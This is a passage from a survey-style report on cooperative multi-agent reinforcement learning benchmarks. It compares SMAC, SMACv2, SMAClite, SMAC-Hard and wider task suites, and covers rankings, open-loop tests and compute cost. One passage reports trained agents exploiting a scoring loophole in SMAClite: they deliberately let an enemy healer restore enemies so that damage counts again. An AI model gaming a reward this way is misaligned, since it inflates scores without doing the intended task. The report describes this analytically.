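A narrow confidence interval shows that a method would probably get the same score again, but not what the agents had to do to get it. If a team can win a map by replaying a memorised sequence of moves, ten runs and a bootstrap interval will only confirm that it wins reliably. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) therefore tests separately whether agents depend on their past observations, on information that other agents hold and on coordination.

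Castro objects to summary scores in general because the best hyperparameters, and the resulting ranking of methods, vary widely between environments. An average over tasks can therefore hide the differences that would explain why a method works.

Defenders of a few shared tasks can argue that a wider suite is no better if its results are noisy. With a fixed computing budget, a group that tests on five times as many tasks can do only a fifth as many runs and tuning trials on each. Gorsane and colleagues cite a related warning that generating benchmark tasks automatically may make research less precise.

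Evidence from single-agent learning partly supports this reply. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tested up to 200 settings for each pairing of an algorithm with a dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, 25 to 50 trials were enough to find most of the improvement in scores, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On tasks with discrete actions, like those in SMAC, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials. Limited tuning may therefore do less harm in a wide suite of discrete tasks than the reply assumes.

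Testing on even one more environment can also reveal more than measuring SMAC results more precisely. Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO and QMIX on six scenarios from a football simulator, again with searches of equal size. MAPPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts, depending on the scenario, and QMIX in 3% to 16%, although the two had been within a few points of each other on most SMAC maps. Advice drawn from SMAC can fail elsewhere. Sharing one network among the agents was essential to MAPPO's results on `MMM2`, but Li and colleagues found that it can make teams less robust when sensors are noisy or a teammate misbehaves.

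## The case for repairing the StarCraft tasks

Stricter reporting rules don't fix the faults in SMAC's maps. Another group of researchers wants to correct those faults and keep everything else. They object that every episode starts from the same position, agents can see almost everything they need, and the enemy follows one simple script. A designer can change all of this without changing how a learning program connects to the game. SMACv2, the best-known repair, has the same programming interface as SMAC, so a research group can switch to it and keep its code, baselines and knowledge of the game.

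### Why a fixed start makes observation unnecessary

Ellis and colleagues point out that when an environment always starts in the same state and always responds to the same actions in the same way, agents need only an open-loop policy, which chooses actions from the time step and the agent's identity alone. In such an environment, the best team passes through the same states in every episode, so its members could write down their actions once and replay them.

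With a fixed start, the five marines from the focus-fire example can avoid overkill by following a timetable, though their plan seemed to need close coordination. Each cell shows which enemy a marine shoots at, under the same assumptions as before.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Marine 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
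| Marine 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Marine 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Marine 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Every enemy receives exactly eight shots, and a marine needs to know only its own row and the round number. If some marines die, they die at the same moment in every episode, so a timetable can allow for that too. If the enemies lined up in a different order each time, enemy 1 would sometimes be at the back and out of range, so the timetable would fail and the marines would have to observe where the enemies are.

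A fixed start also removes any need for agents to share information. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* when one agent sees something that another agent needs but can neither see nor infer. If every episode unfolds in the same way, each agent can learn during training what its teammates will see at each step.

SMAC isn't perfectly deterministic, since details such as the waiting time between shots vary. Ellis and colleagues therefore measured how much that variation matters.

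### Teams that see only the clock

Ellis and colleagues trained closed-loop and open-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop agents received their usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop agents received only the time step and their ID number. Both kinds could use the global state during training. They trained each version three times on each map, except that they ran open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

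| Maps | Result for the open-loop teams |
|---|---|
| `2s3z`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z`, `bane_vs_bane` | MAPPO did as well as with full observations |
| `8m_vs_9m`, `27m_vs_30m` | MAPPO and QMIX both did well, though MAPPO did much better with full observations |
| `MMM2` | QMIX did well |
| `2c_vs_64zg` | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| `5m_vs_6m`, `6h_vs_8z`, `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor` | Neither learned a good policy |

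The open-loop teams did significantly worse overall than the closed-loop ones, but they still had respectable win rates on `MMM2` and `27m_vs_30m`, which Samvelyan and colleagues classed as super hard. Evidently, a map can be hard to learn without requiring agents to respond to what they observe.

These agents still had the mask of valid actions, which reveals which enemies are alive and within range. An agent that always prefers attacking to moving will fire at any enemy that comes within range, even if it cannot see the fight. Some of the open-loop teams' success may therefore come from the mask.

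The four failures are also ambiguous, because two algorithms failing to find an open-loop plan doesn't prove that none exists. On `corridor`, for example, a team has to make a long walk that earns no reward, and it could fail because it never tries the walk.

### Predicting a team's value with its observations hidden

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX in the usual way, recorded about 12,000 episodes from each trained team, and trained a new network to reproduce QMIX's estimate of the team's value at every step. They hid some of the new network's inputs by replacing them with zeros. When they hid all of them, the network had little information except how far into the episode it was.

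The table gives the network's typical error (the root-mean-square error) as a percentage of the average value. The last column is the increase in error when everything is hidden, which the paper calculates from unrounded figures.

| Scenario | Nothing hidden | Everything hidden | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SMAC** | | | |
| `27m_vs_30m` | 3.6 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| `8m_vs_9m` | 3.6 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| `corridor` | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
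| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 4.1 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| `2c_vs_64zg` | 1.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 5.2 | 12 | 7 |
| `5m_vs_6m` | 14 | 21 | 7.3 |
| **SMACv2, five units a side** | | | |
| Protoss | 6.0 | 17.9 | 11.9 |
| Terran | 9.5 | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| Zerg | 15.7 | 33 | 17.6 |

Even on `corridor`, where the open-loop teams learned nothing, the timestep alone predicts the value to within about 8%. This is consistent with open-loop teams failing there because the winning plan is hard to find. Hiding the inputs raises the error more on each of the three SMACv2 scenarios than on any SMAC scenario. Enemy health was the most useful input. On `2c_vs_64zg`, hiding it alone raised the error from 1.8% to 5.5%, which is most of the increase from hiding everything.

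Low errors on this test show that SMAC episodes closely resemble one another, but they don't show that a team could choose its actions from elapsed time alone. A team's value mostly reflects how much reward it can still expect, and elapsed time predicts that well if every fight goes the same way. The choice between two targets, however, can depend on a difference in value of 1% or 2%. The open-loop experiment tests more directly whether elapsed time is enough to act on, and the two results together make a good case that most SMAC maps demand little reaction to events.

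### What SMACv2 changes

SMACv2 attacks the problem at its source by generating a new battle for every episode. Ellis and colleagues made three main changes.

SMACv2's first change is to randomize the teams. StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, which can't fight in the same army. Each SMACv2 scenario therefore uses one race and draws every unit at random from three of that race's unit types, all of which were already in SMAC.

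| Race | 45% chance each | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Stalker, Zealot | Colossus |
| Terran | Marine, Marauder | Medivac |
| Zerg | Zergling, Hydralisk | Baneling |

The rare units would distort the game if they were common. A battle with many Colossi depends mostly on who uses them best. With many Banelings, agents learn to hide in the corners and wait for the enemy's Banelings to blow themselves up. Five agents with three possible types each can form 243 line-ups, and an agent no longer knows in advance which type it will be. Both armies get the same units, except that any extra enemies are drawn separately with the same probabilities.

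The second change is random starting positions. In *reflect* starts, the allied units appear at random points on one side of the map and the enemies at the mirrored points on the other side. In *surround* starts, the allies stand in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.

The third change replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with each unit's real values from the game. Ellis and colleagues set attack ranges to at least 2, because attacking is otherwise too hard for melee units.

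SMACv2 has 15 scenarios, five for each race: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Agents also observe their own position on the map. Ellis and colleagues fixed a bug in how SMAC's reward treated enemies that heal. Researchers can define their own distributions of teams and positions by writing one small class.

Ellis and colleagues then undid the changes one at a time on the five-unit scenarios to see which made the tasks hard. Without random starts, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%. Limiting the variety of units also made the battles much easier, while undoing the change to the ranges had only a small effect. A memoryless policy did significantly worse than a recurrent one but still learned to play reasonably well. The main difficulty of SMACv2 is therefore coping with many different battles, and hidden information matters less.

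### The extended partial observability challenge

In SMACv2, as in SMAC, agents can usually see further than they can shoot and the armies start close together, so an agent can do well by walking up to any enemy it sees and firing. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a separate set of tasks, the extended partial observability challenge (EPO), in which teammates know different things.

1. The first agent to get a particular enemy within sight range can see that enemy as usual from then on. If two agents spot it on the same step, the game picks one of them at random.
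2. The game then makes one random draw for each of the other agents, with probability $p$ of success.
3. An agent whose draw succeeds sees the enemy whenever it comes within range. An agent whose draw fails receives no information about that enemy for the rest of the episode, even when standing next to it.
4. If the first observer dies, the next agent to get the enemy within sight range takes over its role, and the game repeats the draws for the others.

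With six agents and $p = 1$, every agent can see every enemy in its range, as in ordinary SMACv2. With $p = 0.5$, an average of 3.5 agents can see a given enemy, and with $p = 0$ only one can. Ellis and colleagues recommend $p = 0$.

To focus their fire, the six agents then have to attack enemies that most of them can't see. Without messages, an agent can share what it knows only through its behavior.

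The action mask would spoil this test by showing agents which enemies are in range. EPO removes the mask, and an invalid attack order does nothing. When Ellis and colleagues left the mask in, they found little difference between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. They suggest that the mask lets agents put a heavy weight on attacking, since they can never choose an unavailable attack.

EPO has one map per race, with six agents against five enemies. The sixth agent was added because in five-against-five battles, agents were too busy with basic problems for target selection to matter much. With $p = 1$, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps. With $p = 0$, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and $p = 0.5$ was about as hard. QMIX's performance dropped less than MAPPO's when information became scarce. These results come from three training runs per setting, but the gap between $p =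 1$ and $p = 0$ is wide and can be attributed to the visibility of enemies, the only thing that differs.

Like EPO, the SMAC-Comm maps are an attempt to make agents depend on each other's knowledge, and they were designed to emphasise communication. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on a value-based method, tests its method on these maps. In one of them, two Roaches and an Overseer, a flying scout, face four Reapers.

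Ordinary SMACv2 gives agents much less reason to share information. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that normal MAPPO agents do about as well on SMACv2 as agents that see the full state while they play, which suggests that the information hidden from an agent there seldom matters. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* has since examined the same question on old and new maps.

### Scores on SMACv2 since 2022

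Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX for 10 million steps, with three runs each. Win rates were roughly even on the symmetric scenarios and very low on the unequal ones, especially at 20 against 23. All the methods found the Zerg battles hardest. QMIX was well ahead of MAPPO on two Protoss scenarios and otherwise finished close to it, though MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any scenario, which is strong evidence that the repair worked as intended.

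Scores had risen by 2026 but were still well below those on the old maps. In their paper on *MAGIC*, Yu and colleagues ran six methods five times each on five SMAC maps and on the Protoss 5-against-5 scenario from SMACv2. SCIC and PMIC, like *MAGIC*, give agents extra rewards for influencing one another, and GradPS changes how agents share a network. The table gives final win rates in per cent.

| Method | Average of five SMAC maps | SMACv2 Protoss, 5 against 5 |
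|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 70.4 | 36.8 |
| PMIC | 74.4 | 44.3 |
| MAPPO | 78.4 | 47.5 |
| GradPS | 81.3 | 49.5 |
| SCIC | 83.3 | 52.4 |
| *MAGIC* | 89.9 | 66.5 |

The SMACv2 scenario leaves much more room for improvement than the old maps, but the six methods rank in the same order on both. This is only one scenario, and the ranking might differ in larger or unequal battles.

*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026), by contrast, reports that its method does well on the old SMAC but poorly on SMACv2. It attributes the difference to the need to generalise to new battles, and describes the weak scores as a limitation of its method. But its SMACv2 runs were far shorter than the QMIX and MAPPO runs it lists beside them, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tasks and how much from the training time.

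Two papers on learning from recorded games also give a rough idea of QMIX's level. *MASTARS* (2026) used QMIX to produce its SMACv2 recordings and reports that they fell short of near-expert play (a win rate close to 100%). The recordings in *STAIRS-Former* (2026) come from QMIX teams that won 40% to 44% of their games, but those teams were deliberately of medium quality, so that range is not the best QMIX can do.

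Other results are harder to interpret because SMACv2 keeps a flaw in SMAC's reward, which gives points for damage and kills even if the team loses. For example, the slight advantage over QMIX reported in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows up in the return but not in the win rate. The paper argues that the return is the better measure in such cases because the agents learn to maximise it. That is fair to the algorithm, but someone who wants to know which team wins the battle would reasonably prefer the win rate.

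On this evidence, SMACv2 is therefore far from solved, although there is the least evidence for its hardest scenarios. As with SMAC, researchers often choose convenient maps, and many report results for the smallest battles. Yu and colleagues used one 5-against-5 scenario, and *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the 5-against-5 scenario for each race. *STAIRS-Former* includes 3-against-3 battles, which are not among the original 15 scenarios.

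Nobody has established the highest possible win rate on SMACv2. On SMAC, near-perfect results showed that a team could win almost every game. SMACv2 randomises line-ups and starting positions, so some battles of 20 units against 23 may be unwinnable, and a 60% win rate could be further from the best possible score on one scenario than on another.

Small numbers of runs add to the uncertainty. *GRASP* (2026), which tests on both benchmarks, trains for up to 10 million steps with three runs per method, as Ellis and colleagues did. On the old map `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, its method averaged a 78% win rate with a standard deviation of 36 points. With this much variation, three runs are too few to rank methods reliably, and SMACv2 adds more randomness.

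### Changing the opponent

SMACv2 changes the armies but keeps the AI player that commands the enemy, which turns out to do very little. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, suspected that the "very difficult" setting had no effect because the enemy's behaviour looked so simple. On `MMM2`, `2c_vs_64zg` and `corridor`, they kept the random numbers the same, had the learning team act at random, and switched between difficulty levels. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. They then removed the AI player from the game, and the results still did not change.

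The map file gives the enemy units a single order, to march towards a point, usually where the learning team starts, and attack whatever they meet on the way. The game's automatic targeting then decides whom each unit shoots at. A SMAC team therefore learns to beat one fixed behaviour, and Ellis and colleagues noticed teams exploiting it in SMACv2 as well. The enemy chases aggressively, so agents can lure it out of position.

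*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mainly tries to fix this. It lets researchers write their own enemy scripts and have the game pick one at random in each episode. A second learning team can also control the enemy units. In black-box testing, agents train without meeting the edited scripts and then play against them. Deng and colleagues report that learned policies transfer poorly to unseen opponents. They also think SMACv2 may be too hard, because many algorithms fail to converge on it.

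*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the problem using Rutherford and colleagues' SMAX. MAPPO and QMIX won almost every game against the default opponent, but their win rates collapsed when the opponent changed its strategy. Teams trained with either method on a mixture of strategies and starting distances won about 60% of games under conditions they had trained on and about 20% under new ones. Giving MAPPO an extra network that infers the current conditions from past observations closed only a little of the gap.

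The training mixture helped much less than one might hope, so varied opponents are a harder problem than varied armies alone. Kim and colleagues' opponents react to the learning team, but each follows fixed rules throughout an episode. An opponent that learns would add another difficulty, because its weaknesses would change as it trained.

*SLICR* (2026) partly repairs the tasks. It extends SMAC-Hard by training enemy teams with PyMARL and freezing them, then using some as opponents in training and others only in testing. Frozen opponents are more varied than a script but still keep the test repeatable, so researchers can test methods from different papers against the same enemies.

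*HLSMAC* changes both the opponent and the goal. Its 12 scenarios come from the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of tactics. In the scenario named after "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", 14 enemy units attack the team's undefended base while its seven Zealots stand too far away to save it. If the Zealots approach the enemy's own base, the attackers turn back to defend it. Some attackers are faster than others, so they arrive in scattered groups that the Zealots can beat one at a time. A team can win by destroying the enemy base or all the enemy units, as long as its own base survives.

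*HLSMAC* tests planning that SMAC does not test. But the armies and opening positions are the same in every episode, and the enemy's big decisions follow preset triggers. An open-loop policy can succeed under those conditions, so *HLSMAC* needs the same test that exposed this weakness in SMAC. The benchmark also rewards finding one intended trick per map, much like SMAC's own micro-trick maps.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) introduces MessySMAC, which leaves the enemy unchanged but adds randomness to the tasks. It flips the sign of the values in an agent's observation with a set probability and starts each episode with a number of random steps. A flipped value can make an enemy appear on the wrong side, so an agent has reason to check it against earlier observations. Researchers can gradually increase either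 source of randomness to see when a method breaks down, which the fixed SMAC maps don't allow.

### Rebuilding the battles without the game

Some repairs replace StarCraft II itself. The game is closed-source, takes up about 3.7 gigabytes, and requires its own map editor to change a scenario. Michalski and colleagues' SMAClite reproduces SMAC's battles in open Python code, keeps its interface, and stores units and scenarios in plain text files. It uses about 100 megabytes of memory, compared with about 600 for SMAC. With an optional C++ add-on, a step takes 17% to 51% less time than in SMAC, but without it SMAClite is slower than SMAC. SMAX gains far more speed by running on graphics cards.

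Old results carry over to a copy only if it behaves like the original. Michalski and colleagues trained nine algorithms on six SMAClite maps and found largely the same ranking of methods as on SMAC. They also tested teams trained in SMAClite on SMAC without further training. The table gives these teams' average return, which SMAC scales so that a complete victory earns about 20.

| Map | In SMAClite | In SMAC, before training | In SMAC, after training |
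|---|---|---|---|
| `2s_vs_1sc` | 16.22 | 0 | 11.4 |
| `3s5z` | 20 | 3.09 | 8.96 |
| `3s_vs_5z` | 18.1 | 3.13 | 9.33 |
| `MMM2` | 24.63 | 1.87 | 6.70 |
| `corridor` | 20.25 | 3.35 | 4.48 |
| `bane_vs_bane` | 19.14 | 18.97 | 19.84 |

Training in SMAClite helped on every map. Michalski and colleagues conclude that SMAClite and SMAC need similar skills, but the scores support a weaker claim. On `corridor` the trained team scored barely more than an untrained one, and on `bane_vs_bane` the untrained team already scored close to the maximum. Returns on the other maps were well below the maximum. In the five-marine fight, a team could earn 9.3 points and still lose.

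Small differences between the versions explain some of the drop. Attacks land instantly in SMAClite, so a unit can't dodge a blow at the last moment and kiting is harder. The `MMM2` score of 24.63 is above the supposed maximum, which points to a bigger problem. The agents had found a loophole introduced by the new version, where damage to an enemy counts again after the enemy heals. They left the enemy's Medivac alive until last and stopped shooting wounded enemies so that it could heal them.

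*TABX* keeps the small battles but does not try to match StarCraft. Its agents see only a fan-shaped area in front of them and have to turn to look elsewhere. An attack hits whatever is in the space ahead instead of a chosen target. Terrain can hide units, slow them down or hurt them. The scripted enemies have several skill levels and behave according to their role, so fast units try to get around the side and healers stay close to injured teammates. Researchers can alter all of this in a visual editor.

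In *TABX*, IPPO beat MAPPO in three of the eight scenarios, though MAPPO's critic has more information during training. The two had usually performed similarly on SMAC and SMACv2. Learning behaviour also differed considerably between TABX and SMAX on matched scenarios. Battle simulators that look alike are therefore not interchangeable, and a result on one needs checking on another.

### One kind of task

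A larger objection is that, even with these repairs to the armies, positions and scripts, every agent on the learning side still has the same goal, to win a fight. No agent has to bargain, decide whether to trust a teammate, or share a reward that others would like to keep. A learning opponent makes the contest between the two sides harder but doesn't create any conflict within a team. Ellis and colleagues name the restriction to StarCraft II as SMACv2's main limitation and recommend testing on several benchmarks where possible.

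Defenders of repair can reply that one demanding domain is still useful. Ellis and colleagues argue that no existing alternative combined meaningful partial observability, complex dynamics, detailed observations and more than a few agents working together. The card game Hanabi, for example, has meaningful partial observability but at most five players, and a football simulator has complex dynamics but lets agents see the full state. Working within one domain also lets experimenters isolate a cause. With EPO, they can change how many agents see an enemy and leave everything else the same, which is impossible when comparing a football game with a card game.

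This reply holds for questions that battles can test, such as whether a team can handle unfamiliar line-ups or act on information that only one member has. Repairing the battles can't help researchers study agents whose rewards differ.

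## The case for testing on many more shared-reward tasks

Even a perfect StarCraft benchmark would test only one kind of task. Some researchers therefore want to test methods on many different environments while keeping the shared reward, which makes methods easy to compare. They argue that a method's rank on one or two environments doesn't predict its rank on others. If they are right, someone developing warehouse robots can learn little from StarCraft results, however carefully measured.

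A small change to a task can change how algorithms rank. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared single-agent algorithms on two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. In OpenAI's version, an episode ends when the robot falls over. In DeepMind's version, the robot has an extra joint, and after a fall the episode continues but the robot gets no reward. Over 30 runs per method on OpenAI's version, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment matched or beat SAC, a standard algorithm that learns without one. With the same number of runs on DeepMind's version, both got no reward, while SAC still made some progress.

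### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) was the first broad comparison of this kind for recent multi-agent methods. It covered the seven methods described at the start of this report, plus IA2C and MAA2C, which are simpler relatives of IPPO and MAPPO that use each batch of experience for one update instead of several.

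The 25 tasks were six repeated matrix games, four MPE tasks, five SMAC maps, seven Level-Based Foraging tasks and three robot warehouse tasks. Two of the MPE tasks normally have opponents. Papoudakis and colleagues trained those opponents in advance with MADDPG and froze them, so that the remaining agents shared one reward.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and each food item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. In the robot warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and take them back. A robot sees only the 3 × 3 area around it, and the team earns a reward only when it delivers a requested shelf. An untrained team may therefore go a very long time without any reward to learn from.

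Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every method on one task per environment and reused the best settings on that environment's other tasks. They trained each method five times per task. On-policy methods trained for ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, for example 40 million against 4 million in SMAC and the warehouse. The table gives the highest average return during training on one task from each of the four larger environments. The foraging task has four agents and five food items on a 15 × 15 grid, and the warehouse task has four robots in the smallest building.

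| Method | Predator-prey (MPE) | `MMM2` (SMAC) | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 22.2 | 13.7 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| VDN | 24.5 | 18.5 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| QMIX | 31.2 | 18.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| MADDPG | 12.5 | 4.0 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| COMA | 8.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| IA2C | 17.4 | 10.7 | 0.93 | 26.3 |
| MAA2C | 20.0 | 10.4 | 0.95 | 32.5 |
| IPPO | 19.4 | 11.4 | 0.67 | 31.8 |
| MAPPO | 18.5 | 17.8 | 0.70 | 49.4 |

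QMIX came first on predator-prey and just behind VDN on `MMM2`, but sixth in foraging and last in the warehouse, where its robots delivered almost nothing. MAA2C came seventh of nine on `MMM2` but first in foraging. Someone who chose a method from the MPE and SMAC results alone would have picked the wrong kind for foraging and the warehouse.

Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition needs frequent rewards, because a team value that is almost always zero leaves very little to split among the agents. Training length is another possible explanation, since a method trained for 40 million steps has ten times as many chances to stumble on a delivery as one trained for 4 million.

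The gap also depended on the size of the task. On the smallest foraging grid, with two agents and two food items, IQL and VDN collected all the food, as did every actor-critic method except MADDPG and COMA. The scores of IQL and VDN fell only on the larger grids, where agents have to search longer before they earn any reward.

The matrix games exposed a weakness in all nine methods. In one game, two agents each choose one of three actions, 25 times in a row. The best pairs of actions give a reward of 10, a safe pair gives 2, and some mismatches give −25 or lower. A perfect team would score 250, but every method settled on the safe pair and scored 50. SMAC and MPE would not have revealed this, because neither penalizes failed coordination so harshly.

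### Eleven algorithms beyond StarCraft and football

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether newer methods generalize better. Many of these methods had become known for their results on SMAC or on Google Research Football, a simulated game in which a learning team plays scripted opponents. The researchers object that both environments reward skill at beating opponents, such as surviving attacks or tackling, which matters little to robots sharing a warehouse. They chose 21 tasks without opponents.

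Their eleven methods include four that give agents an extra reward for exploring. CDS encourages agents to behave differently from one another, EOI encourages individuality, EMC rewards curiosity, and MASER sets subgoals. CDS and EMC build on QPLEX, MASER on QMIX, and EOI on MAA2C, all older methods. HAPPO and MAT-DEC are newer actor-critic methods.

This time every method got the same number of steps on a given task, from 5 million on the image-based games to 100 million on two kitchen layouts. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained each method five times and tested it over 100 episodes every 50,000 steps. The table shows five of the tasks. In Pressure Plate, agents must stand on plates to open a series of locked rooms for one another. In Cooperative Pong, two agents use paddles to keep a ball in play, and they see the game as images.

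| Method | Foraging, 7 agents | Warehouse, 4 robots | Overcooked, small kitchen | Pressure Plate, 4 agents | Cooperative Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.71 | 6.9 | 286.8 | −282 | −0.3 |
| MAPPO | 0.57 | 17.1 | 280.0 | −136 | 13.2 |
| COMA | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −4,392 | 1.1 |
| QMIX | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −211 | 199.6 |
| QPLEX | 0.00 | 11.7 | 86.7 | −652 | 197.8 |
| HAPPO | 0.00 | 24.1 | 0.0 | −259 | 25.6 |
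| MAT-DEC | 0.08 | 27.9 | 0.0 | −877 | 200.0 |
| CDS | 0.00 | 27.4 | 186.7 | −1,926 | 197.1 |
| EMC | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4,518 | 196.5 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −88 | 104.3 |
| EOI | 0.04 | 12.1 | 280.0 | −3,051 | −1.6 |

EMC and MASER, which had done well on StarCraft tasks with rare rewards, earned nothing in the warehouse or kitchen tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues blame the way both methods use learned action values to decide where to explore. When agents hardly ever receive a reward, those values are close to meaningless, so the agents explore irrelevant places.

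The exploration methods are best judged against the methods they build on, and none of them did better on every task. EMC did worse than QPLEX on four of the five tasks, and both scored zero in foraging. EOI beat MAA2C in the warehouse but scored 0.04 in foraging, where MAA2C scored 0.71. MASER improved on QMIX at Pressure Plate but scored half as much at Pong. Only CDS did well overall against its base method, and it too fell behind at Pressure Plate.

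Changing only the number of agents can change how the methods rank. On Spread, QPLEX had the best score of the eleven methods with four agents and the worst with eight, though its eight-agent runs varied enormously.

This study also reduces the doubt about training length in the earlier one. In the warehouse, QMIX trained for the same 40 million steps as MAPPO and still delivered no shelves. But QPLEX and CDS, which also learn action values, did deliver shelves, so rare rewards are hard for QMIX in particular rather than for value decomposition in general, as Papoudakis and colleagues had suggested.

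Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't run SMAC or the football game themselves. They compared their own results with each method's reputation from other papers. The mismatch may mean that the methods really were better on StarCraft but the advantage didn't transfer, or that they never had much of an advantage. The second explanation is plausible because several successors to QMIX lost their lead when Hu and colleagues retested them with equal tuning. Papadopoulos and colleagues also used the settings that each method's inventors had recommended, without tuning them for the new tasks. They say preliminary tests showed no significant differences, but tuning has large effects on SMAC, which is a reason for caution.

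### What other environments would add

Supporters of a wider set point to demands that MPE and SMAC hardly make.

| Demand | Environment | What the agents do | Nearest thing in MPE or SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team play around a ball | Google Research Football | Pass, dribble and shoot against scripted opponents | Focus fire on a shared target |
| Continuous control of one body | Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Each moves some of the joints of one simulated robot | Separate discs pushing themselves around |
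| Splitting a chain of chores in a tight space | Overcooked | Two cooks fill a pot, wait, and deliver soup | Dividing up landmarks in Spread |
| Specialised roles, trade and long plans | Multi-Agent Craftax | A miner, a forager and a warrior explore a dangerous world | Medivacs healing other units |
| Unfamiliar maps and large teams | CAMAR | Steer to separate goals around obstacles | Random starts in Spread |

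*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) evaluates its methods on nine Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks as well as on SMAC and three MPE tasks, an example of the wider testing that supporters want.

*Multi-Agent Craftax* is the most ambitious of the five. In its cooperative version, only the miner can make pickaxes, only the forager can gather food and water, and only the warrior can make the better swords. To get a stone sword, the warrior has to ask for stone and the miner has to hand it over. Bad teamwork has delayed effects, since a miner whom nobody feeds starves many steps later. The environment generates a new world for each episode, so the team can't memorise a route.

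After a billion steps, MAPPO had a slightly lower final return than IPPO and a value-based method. The paper concludes that MAPPO is overfit to a few popular environments. Three runs per method, with hyperparameters taken from single-agent learning, are not enough evidence for that conclusion. They do show that MAPPO's extra information during training does not guarantee an advantage.

*CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) trained teams of 8 or 32 discs to reach their goals without colliding. On maps with random obstacles, MAPPO's agents reached their goals 83% of the time and IPPO's 41%, although the two methods had performed similarly on SMAC. In mazes, a classical path planner with the full map beat every learning method, succeeding 69% of the time against MAPPO's 57%. Few MARL benchmarks include such a baseline.

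CAMAR also tests three kinds of generalisation separately. Its easy test changes only the starts and goals, its medium test changes the number of agents and the density of obstacles, and its hard test uses street maps of a kind the agents never saw in training. Only part of the reward is shared, however. Each agent is rewarded for its own progress and penalised for its own collisions, and all agents share a bonus for the whole team's success.

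### The objection of cost

Testing on more tasks takes more computing time, and SMAC alone uses a great deal. Papoudakis and colleagues' final experiments took 138,916 CPU hours, or nearly 16 years on a single core, not counting the hyperparameter search. Each SMAC run used five cores, while each run in the other environments used one.

Stricter rules require even more computing time. One copy of StarCraft II plays about 83 steps per second on `2s3z`, so it takes 67 hours to play the 20 million steps that Gorsane and colleagues allow on-policy methods. At that speed, ten runs on each of the 14 maps would take about 9,400 hours, or more than a year, not counting the time spent on learning. Researchers finish sooner by running several copies at once, but then they need more processors.

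Rutherford and colleagues address the problem with JaxMARL, whose environments use JAX, a Python library that compiles code for graphics cards. Normally the environment runs on the computer's main processor and the neural networks on a graphics card, and the two exchange data at every step. In JaxMARL, the game, the networks and the learning all run on the same card, so the data stay there and the card can advance thousands of copies of the game at the same time. The table gives steps per second with agents acting at random.

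| Task | Original, 1 copy | JaxMARL, 1 copy | JaxMARL, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 83,000 | 5,500 | 40 million |
| Overcooked | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17 million |
| Hanabi | 2,100 | 1,400 | 5 million |
| `2s3z` | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |
| `27m_vs_30m` | 27 | 150 | 190,000 |

A single copy of Spread runs 15 times slower on the GPU. The speedup comes from running many copies in parallel, so methods that can learn from many games at once benefit most.

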